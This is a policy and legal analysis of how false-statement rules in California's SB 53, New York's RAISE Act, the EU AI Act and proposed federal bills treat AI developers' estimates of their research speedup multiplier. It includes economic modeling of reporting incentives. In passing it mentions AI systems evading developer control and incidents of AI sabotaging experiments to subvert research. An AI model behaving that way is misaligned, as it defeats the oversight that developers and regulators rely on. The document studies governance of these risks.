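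A second, temporary protection applies between 2027 and 2030, when the state can penalize a company over scope 3 only for failing to file. The wording doesn't make clear whether 2030 is included, but Risilience (2025), a vendor of climate-risk software, reads the protection as lasting through 2029. During this period, even a company that knowingly reports a false scope 3 figure faces no penalty under SB 253, though other laws against deception might apply. California presumably wanted companies to start estimating before it judged the quality of their estimates.

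Companies get no such safe harbor for scopes 1 and 2, where they have fuel records and electricity bills. An AI law could likewise hold developers strictly to their counts of code and computing power, but protect a reasonable, good-faith estimate of the multiplier.

The first reports, covering only scopes 1 and 2, were due on November 10, 2026. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) explains that the California Air Resources Board, which runs the program, would accept reports that companies had already prepared for other purposes. A company that had no scope 1 or 2 data on December 5, 2024, and wasn't collecting any, could submit a letter saying so instead.

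Excusing companies that haven't measured anything would normally give other companies a reason to stop measuring. But the board announced its leniency on the cutoff date, December 5, 2024, so a company that stopped collecting data in response would not have qualified. An AI regulator that wants to be lenient in the first year could also set the cutoff on the day of its announcement.

### Can a state compel an estimate?

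The day before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a challenge to SB 253 and a related law, SB 261. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argued that both laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the decision a partial victory for the business groups.

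The court let scope 1 and 2 reporting continue. It treated these reports as factual information about a company's own operations that matters to investors, and the government has more freedom to compel that kind of commercial speech.

The court applied a much stricter test to the Scope 3 requirement because it concerns other people's conduct, and held that the requirement probably failed, partly because the estimates would be inaccurate. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have to collect data from suppliers or rely on industry averages. The court thought neither was accurate enough to justify the requirement over less burdensome alternatives, such as voluntary reports or estimates by the state. California's safe harbor protected companies from being punished for poor estimates, but it didn't stop the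 court from counting that poor quality against the requirement to produce them.

SB 261 requires companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The court held that all of SB 261 was probably unconstitutional, because it asks companies for predictions and for judgments on a "speculative and contested policy question" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

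The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges partly dissented. The trial court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in effect without the scope 3 reporting requirement. If it can't, California may also lose the scope 1 and 2 reports.

A compulsory AI research multiplier would fall between these categories. It describes the developer's own operations, as scope 1 does, and investors plainly care about it. But it depends on a judgment about research that never took place. A developer could argue that the state was forcing it to take a side in a public dispute over how fast AI is progressing. The state would answer that a company can report an estimate about its own business without endorsing any policy. The state's argument seems better, though the accuracy problem would remain. The court's suggestion that the state make its own estimates would help little, since the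 company holds most of the evidence.

A prescribed method would help the state here too, because a company that multiplies its survey result by the regulator's factor expresses little opinion of its own.

### The SEC's abandoned climate rule

In 2022, the SEC proposed making some public companies disclose scope 3 emissions, with a safe harbor like California's for figures given on a reasonable basis and in good faith. Companies objected to the cost and difficulty of collecting the data, and the final rule of March 2024 dropped the scope 3 requirement and its safe harbor.

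The final rule kept a narrower safe harbor. It treated companies' climate targets, plans for moving to cleaner energy, analyses of future scenarios and internal carbon prices as forward-looking statements under the PSLRA, except for any historical facts in them. The safe harbor did not cover last year's emissions, even if the company had estimated them, so a company's goal for 2035 had more protection than its estimate for 2025. The PSLRA similarly protects a forecast of the multiplier but not a statement of its current value.

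No company ever relied on the safe harbor. The SEC suspended the rule a month after adopting it, while courts considered challenges to it, and stopped defending it in March 2025 (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule, arguing that it exceeded the agency's authority (Debevoise, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The comment period closed on August 3. We therefore can't learn from this rule whether its safe harbor would have made climate disclosures more candid.

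### What a formula for the multiplier would need

The officer certifying the 1.9 estimate would probably like a version of Part 98 for AI research. The officer could then certify that the company ran the required survey and did the required arithmetic, without having to worry about whether the estimate was right.

A regulator would first have to define the research speedup, including whether it is measured against an earlier period or against the same period without AI. The definition would also have to specify which tools count as AI and whether "research" includes gains that come only from training with more computing power.

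An inspector would have to be able to check the inputs. If the method started from a staff survey, the rule would need to fix the question, who receives it and how many must answer, since METR's respondents gave very different answers when asked about the speed and the value of their work. The rule would also need to cover missing data. It could follow the acid rain program and require a developer that surveyed too few people to assume a labor uplift near the top of the range its staff reported. This would discourage the developer from leaving people out if a high multiplier brought unwelcome duties, but a developer that wanted to impress investors might welcome the high default.

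The regulator would then have to choose a conversion from labor uplift to the multiplier, and the comparison with burning gas fails at this step. A laboratory can burn natural gas and measure the carbon dioxide. The carbon in the fuel has to go somewhere, so the result hardly depends on who runs the plant, and it will be the same next year. But nobody can run the same AI company both with and without AI to measure the conversion, and METR's experiments on individual tasks had their own problems.

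Without a decisive experiment, competent people choose different conversions. Anthropic's March staff poll comes out above 2 under Kwa's conversion and below 2 under Cotra's. If the law set a threshold at 2, a regulator's choice between the two would determine whether Anthropic had crossed it. Every developer would argue for the formula that suited it, as the oil and gas companies did.

Any formula would also go out of date quickly. Companies had more than twenty years to try out the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard, first published in 2001, before California made it compulsory. But AI tools change within months. A formula fitted to researchers who wrote code with an AI assistant may be badly wrong for researchers who supervise dozens of agents, and the benchmarks that might reveal the error are getting too easy for the best models. Outsiders can't easily improve the formula,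 because developers treat much of the relevant data as confidential.

So a regulator who had to write the rule now would do better to prescribe how companies measure the inputs than how they convert them into a multiplier. The officer would certify, as under Part 98, that the company had run the survey and counted its computing power in the required way. The officer would then certify, as under the Toxics Release Inventory, that the multiplier was a reasonable estimate, and state the exponent used to calculate it. The regulator should also require the company's own best estimate if it differs from the reported figure, because otherwise a developer could comply with every rule while reporting a number it didn't believe.

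## False-statement rules in frontier AI laws

No frontier AI law yet requires an officer to certify an AI research multiplier. But California already bans materially false statements about some AI risks, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union can fine developers that mislead its regulators. None of the three rules penalizes an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, as long as the developer took reasonable care. It is less clear whether the rules cover multipliers at all.

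### California's ban and its exception

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The main false-statement rules are in *California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025), which bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it also covers blog posts and interviews.

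The law exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception late, in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, and replaced public reporting on models used only inside the company with confidential summaries.

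These changes make the exception harder to police. Whether a statement was honest and reasonable depends on what the developer believed and how it reached its conclusion. Without audits, the state will mostly learn this from its own investigations or from whistleblowers. SB 53 protects whistleblowing employees who work on these risks, but the amendments removed that protection from contractors.

The exception requires good faith "and" reasonableness, so a developer has to meet both conditions. If the officer's 1.9 appeared in a statement that SB 53 covers, the exception would protect an honest and reasonable estimate that turned out to be wrong. A figure that the company didn't believe would fail the good-faith condition, even if another company could reasonably have reached it. A sincere company that relied on six enthusiasts would fail the reasonableness condition. A typing error would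 probably be excusable only if the company had sensible checks that missed it. The result is close to a negligence rule, with added liability for a false figure that was reasonable but that the company didn't believe.

SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. The SEC's Rule 175, which has similar conditions, puts the burden on the accuser. In California, each side generally has to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense, so the answer depends on whether the exception is a defense. Courts seem more likely to treat it as one, because it follows the ban in a separate paragraph and courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies. But the committee's analysis described the exception as clarifying what counts as a materially false or misleading statement, and under that reading the state would have to prove bad faith or unreasonableness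 as part of its case.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. A developer that can no longer find the survey behind its 1.9 estimate would probably lose if it had to prove that the estimate was reasonable, but would probably win if the state had to prove that it wasn't.

### Is a multiplier a statement about catastrophic risk?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

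The list doesn't include the speed of AI research. An executive who tells a conference that AI has made the company's research 1.9 times faster is making a claim about productivity, which SB 53 probably doesn't cover even if it is a lie.

The same figure can fall under the ban when a developer uses it to support a claim about risk. Suppose a developer writes that its models are unlikely to evade its control soon because AI has not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. If the company's analysts believe that AI has already doubled that speed, the statement about risk is misleading.

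A large developer is more exposed if its framework includes a threshold for AI research, because denying that it has reached the threshold is arguably a statement about how it is implementing the framework. Developers choose their own thresholds, and Chan and colleagues, who work mostly at the research group GovAI, quote several. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, so a multiplier is directly relevant to it. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model whose impact is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A false figure for labor uplift would be more relevant to that threshold than a false multiplier.

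A developer could also leave automated research out of its framework. With no threshold for automated research, it could not make a false statement about having reached one. SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of the developer's models, but the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires any disclosure specific to automated research.

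### New York removes "knowingly"

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a different rule. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, as the National Law Review reports.

Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the Act closer to California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amendments, removes the word "knowingly" and makes the ban and the exception nearly identical to SB 53's.

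This makes more errors punishable. A developer that sincerely trusted a baseless method was safe under the original wording, because it didn't know its figure was wrong, but the amended wording also requires it to have been reasonable. The ban now also extends beyond the documents the Act requires. But the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, although the ban covers smaller ones too.

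The amended Act separately penalizes false information in the statement that a large developer must file about its names, addresses and owners. The penalty is $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct the false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. This clause has no good-faith exception and has little need for one, because a company can easily check facts such as its own address. California's emissions law similarly protects estimates of scope 3 emissions but not estimates of a company's own emissions.

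The disclosure rules in both states bind the company, and neither state requires a named officer to certify the company's risk reports. New York could add that requirement sooner than California. Its Department of Financial Services will run the program and can make rules "as needed", a broader power than California gave its agency. The department already requires the top executives of banks and insurers to certify each year that their companies complied with its cybersecurity rules, or to admit that they didn't. It might also specify what records a developer needs to show that an estimate was reasonable.

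Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both laws could be prime targets of an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

### Misleading the European Commission

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, including the models behind all the leading chatbots. One ground for a fine is a finding that the provider intentionally or negligently answered a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

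The Act needs no separate exception for honest estimates, because a provider that was honest and careful has acted neither intentionally nor negligently. The Commission has to prove fault, whereas in California it is unclear who bears the burden of proof. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they submit.

This rule covers "incomplete" information, so a true answer can violate it. If the Commission asks for a developer's estimate of its multiplier and the basis for it, and the developer sends only "1.9" when its analysts gave a range of 1.4 to 2.6, the answer is true but incomplete. Under SB 53, the state would have to argue that leaving out the range made the figure misleading.

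Article 101 covers information that a provider gives the Commission on request, so it doesn't apply to estimates the Commission never asked for. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without being asked, but a rise in the research speedup multiplier isn't a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the Act applies to models on the EU market and that its application to models a company uses only internally is less certain, though LawAI thinks a broader reading is arguable. This limit matters because METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on unreleased models, and a developer asked about those models might dispute the Commission's right to an answer.

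LawAI also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as regulators do in aviation. That safe harbor would encourage companies to disclose incidents, but it wouldn't settle how to treat a company that reports on time and gets the estimate wrong.

### Federal proposals

Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. This rule would cover any AI report that Congress requires unless the new law provides otherwise, which one proposal might do by accident.

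The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would give developers seven days to report certain events and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce. These include evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Much of today's speedup comes from researchers giving tasks to AI systems, so a developer could argue that it isn't "unprompted" and needn't be reported.

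The bill has no clause on false statements and requires no officer to certify a report. A developer that reports falsely may still have breached its duty to describe the activity in detail. The Secretary could then impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation, after considering the developer's culpability and any good-faith effort to comply. Good faith would therefore reduce the penalty but not rule it out. The bill allows for early uncertainty, since a report need only include what the developer knows at the time, and the developer adds to it later.

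To encourage candor, the bill also bars the use of a report in any civil or criminal case against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the bill's own requirements. Read literally, this could stop prosecutors from using a false report as evidence against the company that lied in it. The bar mentions only the developer, so prosecutors might still be able to use the report against an employee who wrote the lie. Congress could let them use it against the developer too by adding an exception for knowingly false reports.

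The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish frameworks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow them. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other. The auditor could then detect a developer's false claim to have followed its own procedure for assessing automated research.

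The bill would also license private organizations to judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate. Each applicant would submit a plan of its tests and methods, and the government would revoke its license if it found the plan "materially misleading or inaccurate". That standard has no mental-state requirement, so a verifier that honestly chose a method that later proved inaccurate could lose its license. A developer in California that made the same mistake would be protected if it had acted reasonably. The stricter standard might be defensible for a license, which exists to assure the public that the verifier is competent, but it would discourage verifiers from giving a firm estimate of anything as uncertain as the multiplier.

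The White House Accord, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, so breaking one doesn't by itself incur a statutory penalty. A company could still be liable under other laws if it falsely told investors that it had kept a commitment.

The table compares the rules that name a penalty.

| Law | Statements covered | When an error is punishable | Maximum penalty |
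|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following the framework | If materially false or misleading, unless honest and reasonable | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Documents produced under the Act | If the developer knew | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
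| EU AI Act | Answers to the Commission's requests | If intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Reports to the Secretary of Commerce | If the error breaches the reporting duty | $2 million a day |

### Should developers have to report their speedup?

Since these laws mostly leave out the multiplier, several groups have proposed ways to get more information about automated research. They disagree about who should see that information and whether the law should require its disclosure.

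IFP wants companies to publish, among other things, how fast their models are improving and why, how they divide their computing power, and how often humans review AI's work. Outside experts could then model the trends, and governments could prepare better. IFP thinks the commercial objections are manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical facts already. How far a particular company has automated its research is less widely known, but IFP thinks the public interest in knowing this outweighs the company's desire for secrecy.

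Even so, IFP recommends against a legal mandate for this information. It wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage risk, what incidents occur, and how they intend their models to behave. IFP's general criteria for policy may explain why it stops there. It favors measures that would impose little burden if automated research proves less dangerous than feared, and it wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that could be misused. Companies can describe their safety procedures without settling a scientific dispute, but a mandatory speedup figure would need an official method and officials to enforce it.

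Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and suggest four of them for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. The first is how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run. The second is the number of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. The other two are the distribution of computing power across activities and the *capital share*, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing.

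They prefer confidentiality because some of these figures would help competitors. A breakdown of computing power reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them, and information about major decisions reveals its strategy. Publishing subversion incidents could expose weaknesses in the company's systems.

None of the four metrics is a multiplier, and converting them into one would be difficult. A developer that spends $6 billion of its $8 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 75%. If higher chip prices raise its computing costs by a fifth, the share becomes 78% without any more automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. They also warn that the metrics could miss a sudden change. AI might do nearly everything while progress still depends on one human task, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that task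 would barely change the metrics but could greatly speed up progress.

Staff surveys of productivity are among the 14, but the paper leaves these to companies and outside researchers. The answers are subjective and can miss gains from tasks that people no longer regard as their job. A researcher who stopped writing tests a year ago because AI writes them may not count the time saved.

ARI wants mandatory reports to the federal government, modeled on the quarterly and event-driven reports that listed companies file with the SEC. A developer would also have four business days to report a material change in automation between quarters. ARI argues that automated research could speed up every other danger and advance faster than the government updates its safety standards. It also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the government should start collecting information while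 people still understand the work. ARI's last argument is that companies hold the evidence about whether AI research will keep accelerating or stall, and they have reasons to keep it private.

ARI has the better argument on mandatory reporting, at least for the auditable measures, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the numbers become awkward. IFP's caution is more persuasive for the multiplier itself, and even ARI would accept developers' own estimates only as a supplement. None of the groups proposes making developers certify a multiplier as the main measure, so they disagree less than they seem to.

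Requiring companies to report figures doesn't guarantee that they will do so honestly. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organizations check the results or run the surveys themselves, using the same questions everywhere. ARI promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. But the government could tighten a developer's reporting obligations after examining its filings, so a developer might still be worse off for truthfully reporting a high figure.

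### Does the ban reward silence?

Critics worry that SB 53's ban on false statements about risk will discourage companies from discussing the subject, since the ban doesn't penalize silence. If a researcher says on a podcast that AI might soon double the pace of research, the state has a statement to investigate, which it wouldn't have if the researcher had declined to appear. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid the subject, and the ban adds a legal one.

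The exception for sincere and reasonable statements protects a researcher who turns out to be wrong. It also favors candor about uncertainty, since "probably below 2, but we can't rule it out" is easier to defend than "below 2". The protection is less useful if the company has to prove that it applies, because its lawyers may decide that it is safer not to allow interviews at all.

SB 53 also limits how much developers can leave unsaid by requiring reports. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The ban on false statements gives it a reason to write these summaries honestly.

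But the quarterly summaries have to cover only the assessments that a developer chose to conduct, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly, as LawAI points out in separate advice to California. Similarly, a deliberate-ignorance standard would probably fail to catch a developer that never commissions a study of its multiplier. A large developer has to follow its framework, so it can't skip an assessment promised there. It writes the framework itself, though, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

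LawAI recommends replacing the summaries with compulsory quarterly risk reports that cover automated AI research. A developer would have to include any finding that a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also have to tell the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level it last reported. An executive order has directed a California state agency to recommend amendments to the incident-reporting rules, which gives the state a chance to consider LawAI's proposal.

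The critics' objection therefore holds for interviews and blog posts, where a company can still say nothing. Requiring reports addresses the objection only to the extent that the law specifies what a developer must assess.

### When investors and regulators hear different things

A developer may be tempted to understate its multiplier to a safety regulator and overstate it to investors, which would create two records that contradict each other.

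In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, the lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain how investors could use this, and describe a suit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account came out only after California suspended Cruise's permit. A federal court compared what regulators had learned with what Cruise had told the public, and in March 2025 it let key claims go ahead. The mismatch helped the investors allege that Cruise's statements were misleading and that Cruise had the necessary state of mind.

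The court also let investors sue over the description of the cars as "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines the term. They couldn't sue over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean that nobody sat at the wheel. Similarly, "we have not met our threshold" is easier to test than "AI has significantly accelerated our research", because it refers to a definition the developer has published. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public for this reason. That advice is sensible for companies, but it would give investors less precise information.

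Comparing records works only if the figures measure the same thing. A developer could honestly tell a regulator that its AI research multiplier is 1.7 and tell investors that its models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The second figure is its observed acceleration, which also includes the effects of hiring and other causes. A reader who saw both figures without definitions might suspect a lie. Using the same definition in all filings would protect honest developers from that suspicion and make dishonest ones easier to catch.

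Confidentiality also limits the comparison. California exempts the internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so investors may not know what a company told the state until they obtain the company's copies in a lawsuit. In a federal securities case, they generally can't get those copies until they defeat the company's motion to dismiss. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would go further and keep reports filed under it out of lawsuits against the developer altogether, although investors could still use the same facts if they found them elsewhere.

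A new Connecticut law may also help investors. Pao and colleagues report that it requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. An executive who has received a summary will find it harder to claim ignorance of its contents.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2" under the three laws

SB 53 was in force when Anthropic made its statement in August 2026, but California would first have to show that the law covers the statement. The statement appeared in a report about the risks of automated research, next to a conclusion that those risks were low. If those risks included models evading control, Anthropic's statement probably counts as part of a statement about catastrophic risk.

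The state could also call the speedup estimate a statement about Anthropic's framework, because the factor of 2 is a threshold in the company's scaling policy. Anthropic could more plausibly respond that describing the speed of its research isn't a claim that it complied with the policy than that the policy is voluntary and some other document is its framework under SB 53. The second argument looks weak because the law defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

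If the law applies, Anthropic has a good argument that it acted in good faith, because the statement matched its private central estimate. The state would do better to argue that the public wording was unreasonable. Anthropic's analysts had a sound basis for thinking the multiplier was probably below 2, but the company knew it might be 2 or higher, and the words "not yet" omitted that uncertainty.

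Anthropic could reply that it had warned readers its assessment had become less certain. A court would probably find the statement reasonable if that warning appeared near it. Otherwise the case would be close, and the outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic would face a penalty of at most $1 million for the statement.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so it doesn't apply to the August statement. If Anthropic repeated the sentence after that date, the analysis would be the same as in California, but the facts would be worse for Anthropic, which could hardly call it reasonable to leave out its November determination that it had met its threshold. Under New York's original wording, the state would have had to prove that Anthropic knew the statement was false or misleading, and that it appeared in a document the Act required.

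The EU's rule on misleading information wouldn't cover the public report either, since Anthropic didn't write it in answer to a request from the Commission. But if the Commission had asked in August for Anthropic's best estimate and its reasons, an answer containing only the public sentence would have been incomplete, and the private report would have proved it. Anthropic could not easily have called the omission an oversight, because it had already written that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible. Sending the Commission the private report would have removed most of the risk, even if the true figure later turned out to be 2.3.

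## How the liability rule changes the number reported

California, New York and the EU all spare a developer that was honest and careful but got its estimate wrong. A legislature could drop that protection if it found that litigating good faith took too long, and penalize every multiplier that proved wrong. No AI developer has faced such a rule, but a sensible developer could respond by reporting so vaguely that it would hardly ever be wrong, shifting its number toward the less heavily penalized error, or not measuring at all.

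### A developer that believes its multiplier is about 1.9

Suppose, for illustration, that the officer's analysts' honest belief about last quarter's multiplier is *lognormal*, meaning that the multiplier's logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape suits a ratio because twice the median and half the median count as equally far off. The median is 1.9, so the analysts think the multiplier is as likely to be above 1.9 as below it. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.16, which gives about a two-in-three chance that the multiplier is between 1.6 and 2.2, and a 95% chance that it is between 1.4 and 2.6.

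The chance that the speedup is 2 or more is about 37%. The natural logarithm of 2/1.9 is 0.051, which puts 2 at 0.32 standard deviations above the median of 1.9, and about 37% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

We assume for now that somebody will discover the true multiplier a year later, and that the regulator will compare it with the number on the form. In reality this may never happen.

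### Reporting too vaguely to be wrong

A strict rule would fine the developer if its reported figure is off by more than 10%. Even a developer that did everything right and reported the safest single figure, almost exactly 1.9, would have about a 53% chance of being fined. The 10% margin covers about 0.63 standard deviations on each side, and only 47% of a bell curve lies within that range.

If the form accepts a range, and the regulator fines only ranges that miss the truth, the developer is much safer. "Between 1.4 and 2.6" misses 5% of the time, and "between 1.2 and 3" about 0.4% of the time, so the developer's lawyers will prefer the wider range. They may like "AI has significantly accelerated our research" even better, because no later measurement could show it to be off by 10%. Companies similarly made their earnings forecasts less precise after investors sued them.

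The padded range misinforms the regulator. If the regulator takes "1.2 to 3" as the analysts' actual 95% range, it will put the chance of a multiplier of 2.5 or more at about 12%, when the analysts think it is 4%. If the regulator suspects padding, it has to guess how much the analysts widened the range.

The legislature could instead require a single figure and tolerate larger errors. To reduce the chance of a fine to 5%, it would have to allow errors of up to 30%. That would also excuse a developer that correctly believed its multiplier was 2.4 but reported 1.9.

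### Shifting the number toward the cheaper error

Now suppose the fine grows with the error. The developer pays $1 million for every 0.1 by which its figure is too high, and $3 million for every 0.1 by which it is too low. A safety agency might well choose a rule like this, because an understatement leaves it unprepared.

If the developer raises its figure from 1.90 to 1.91, it saves $300,000 if the truth is higher and pays an extra $100,000 if the truth is lower. These are about equally likely, so it raises the figure. It should keep going until the truth is three times as likely to be below its figure as above it, which is the 75th percentile of its belief. In general,

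best percentile = cost of understating ÷ (cost of understating + cost of overstating).

If understating costs three times as much as overstating, the best report is the 75th percentile, which is about 2.1 here. If overstating costs three times as much, the best report is the 25th percentile, about 1.7. The analysts believe the same thing in both cases, but only the first rule puts their report above the threshold of 2. A smaller difference in fines would also do this, since the best report passes 2 once understating costs about 1.7 times as much as overstating.

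Under the rule that punishes understatement more, the average fine is about $5.1 million for a report of 1.9 and about $4.1 million for a report of 2.1. The developer would therefore pay about $1 million more on average for certifying what it believes. If the form asks for a best estimate, reporting 2.1 means certifying a figure the developer does not believe. Strict liability rewards this because the fine does not depend on belief.

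A report of 2 or more may also bring new duties. The average fine for reporting 1.99 is about $4.4 million, only about $330,000 more than for reporting 2.1. If the new duties would cost the developer more than that difference, it does best to report 1.99. A legislature that wanted to discourage understatement could therefore receive many figures just under the threshold.

Asking for a "conservative" estimate makes this worse. A conservative figure is high for a safety regulator, who worries about underestimating the speed of research, but low for an investor, who worries about paying for progress that isn't happening. An officer could therefore defend either 2.1 or 1.7 as conservative. Developers should instead be asked for the figure they think is equally likely to be too high or too low.

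### Deciding whether to measure

Economists have studied a similar choice in the law of accidents. Suppose a factory doesn't know whether a leak would do $2 million or $7 million of damage, and thinks the two equally likely. A $1 million upgrade would cut the chance of a leak from 30% to 10%, which is worth buying only if a leak would do $7 million of damage. Without a study, the factory goes by the average of $4.5 million and doesn't upgrade, so the expected damage is $1.35 million. With a study, it upgrades only in the $7 million case, and the average cost of upgrades and damage together falls to $1.15 million, so the study is worth $200,000 to society.

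Under strict liability the factory pays for all the damage, so the study is worth $200,000 to the factory too. This is the main result of *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) explains that results under negligence are less predictable because they depend on how courts treat ignorance.

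If a court judges the factory by what it actually knew, the ignorant factory was right not to upgrade and pays nothing. If it did a study, it would have to spend $1 million half of the time, so ignorance saves it $500,000 on average. But if the court treats the failure to investigate as negligence in itself, the ignorant factory pays for all the damage. The study is then worth $850,000 to the factory, more than it is worth to society.

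Insurance can weaken these incentives. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious firm may prefer to buy insurance and stay uninformed, because finding out is a gamble on whether its costs will be low or high.

A false-statement rule applies only to a developer that makes a statement, whereas a factory's leak does damage whether or not the factory has said anything. The case for strict liability therefore depends on who has to report. Suppose the fine is a flat $1 million for a figure more than 10% off, and a better study would reduce the spread of the analysts' belief from 0.16 to 0.08. That study would cut the chance of a fine from 53% to 21%.

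If every developer must report a single figure, the study saves about $320,000 in expected fines. If reporting is optional, the study saves nothing, because a developer can avoid fines by not reporting, while even a well-informed report has a 21% chance of a fine. If developers must report an estimate only when they have one, a developer without an estimate risks no fine, so a study would add $210,000 in expected fines on top of its own cost.

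The table shows how each rule would affect a developer that cared only about legal risk.

| Rule | Report optional | Report compulsory | Report only what is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Say nothing | Measure well, but report vaguely or shade if the form allows it | Don't measure |
| Negligence | Say nothing, or measure carefully enough to speak | Measure as carefully as courts require, and no more | Don't measure, though a careful estimate is safe |
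| Actual knowledge | Speak on weak evidence, or say nothing | Rely on a cheap survey | Don't measure, or stop at a convenient answer |

An actual-knowledge rule protects any honest figure, so better evidence adds no legal protection. It may even be unwelcome, because a second study as informative as all the evidence the analysts already have would have about a one-in-three chance of raising their best estimate past 2.

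Real developers also measure speedups for their own purposes, such as deciding how to divide computing power between projects. They are therefore unlikely to know nothing about their speedup, but they may not have a study that would satisfy a regulator.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, by the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, examines how disclosure rules affect a firm's decision to investigate. In their model, firms can pay to find out how dangerous their products are, and buyers can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has unfavorable information or none at all.

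Suppose many developers have multipliers distributed like the analysts' belief, and half have measured theirs. If developers benefit from reporting low figures, those that find high ones stay silent. The silent group consists of developers that never measured, whose multipliers average 1.92, and those that found more than about 2.0, whose multipliers average 2.25. The group's average is about 2.0, so a regulator should assume that figure for any silent developer. A developer that has found 2.3 therefore benefits from staying silent.

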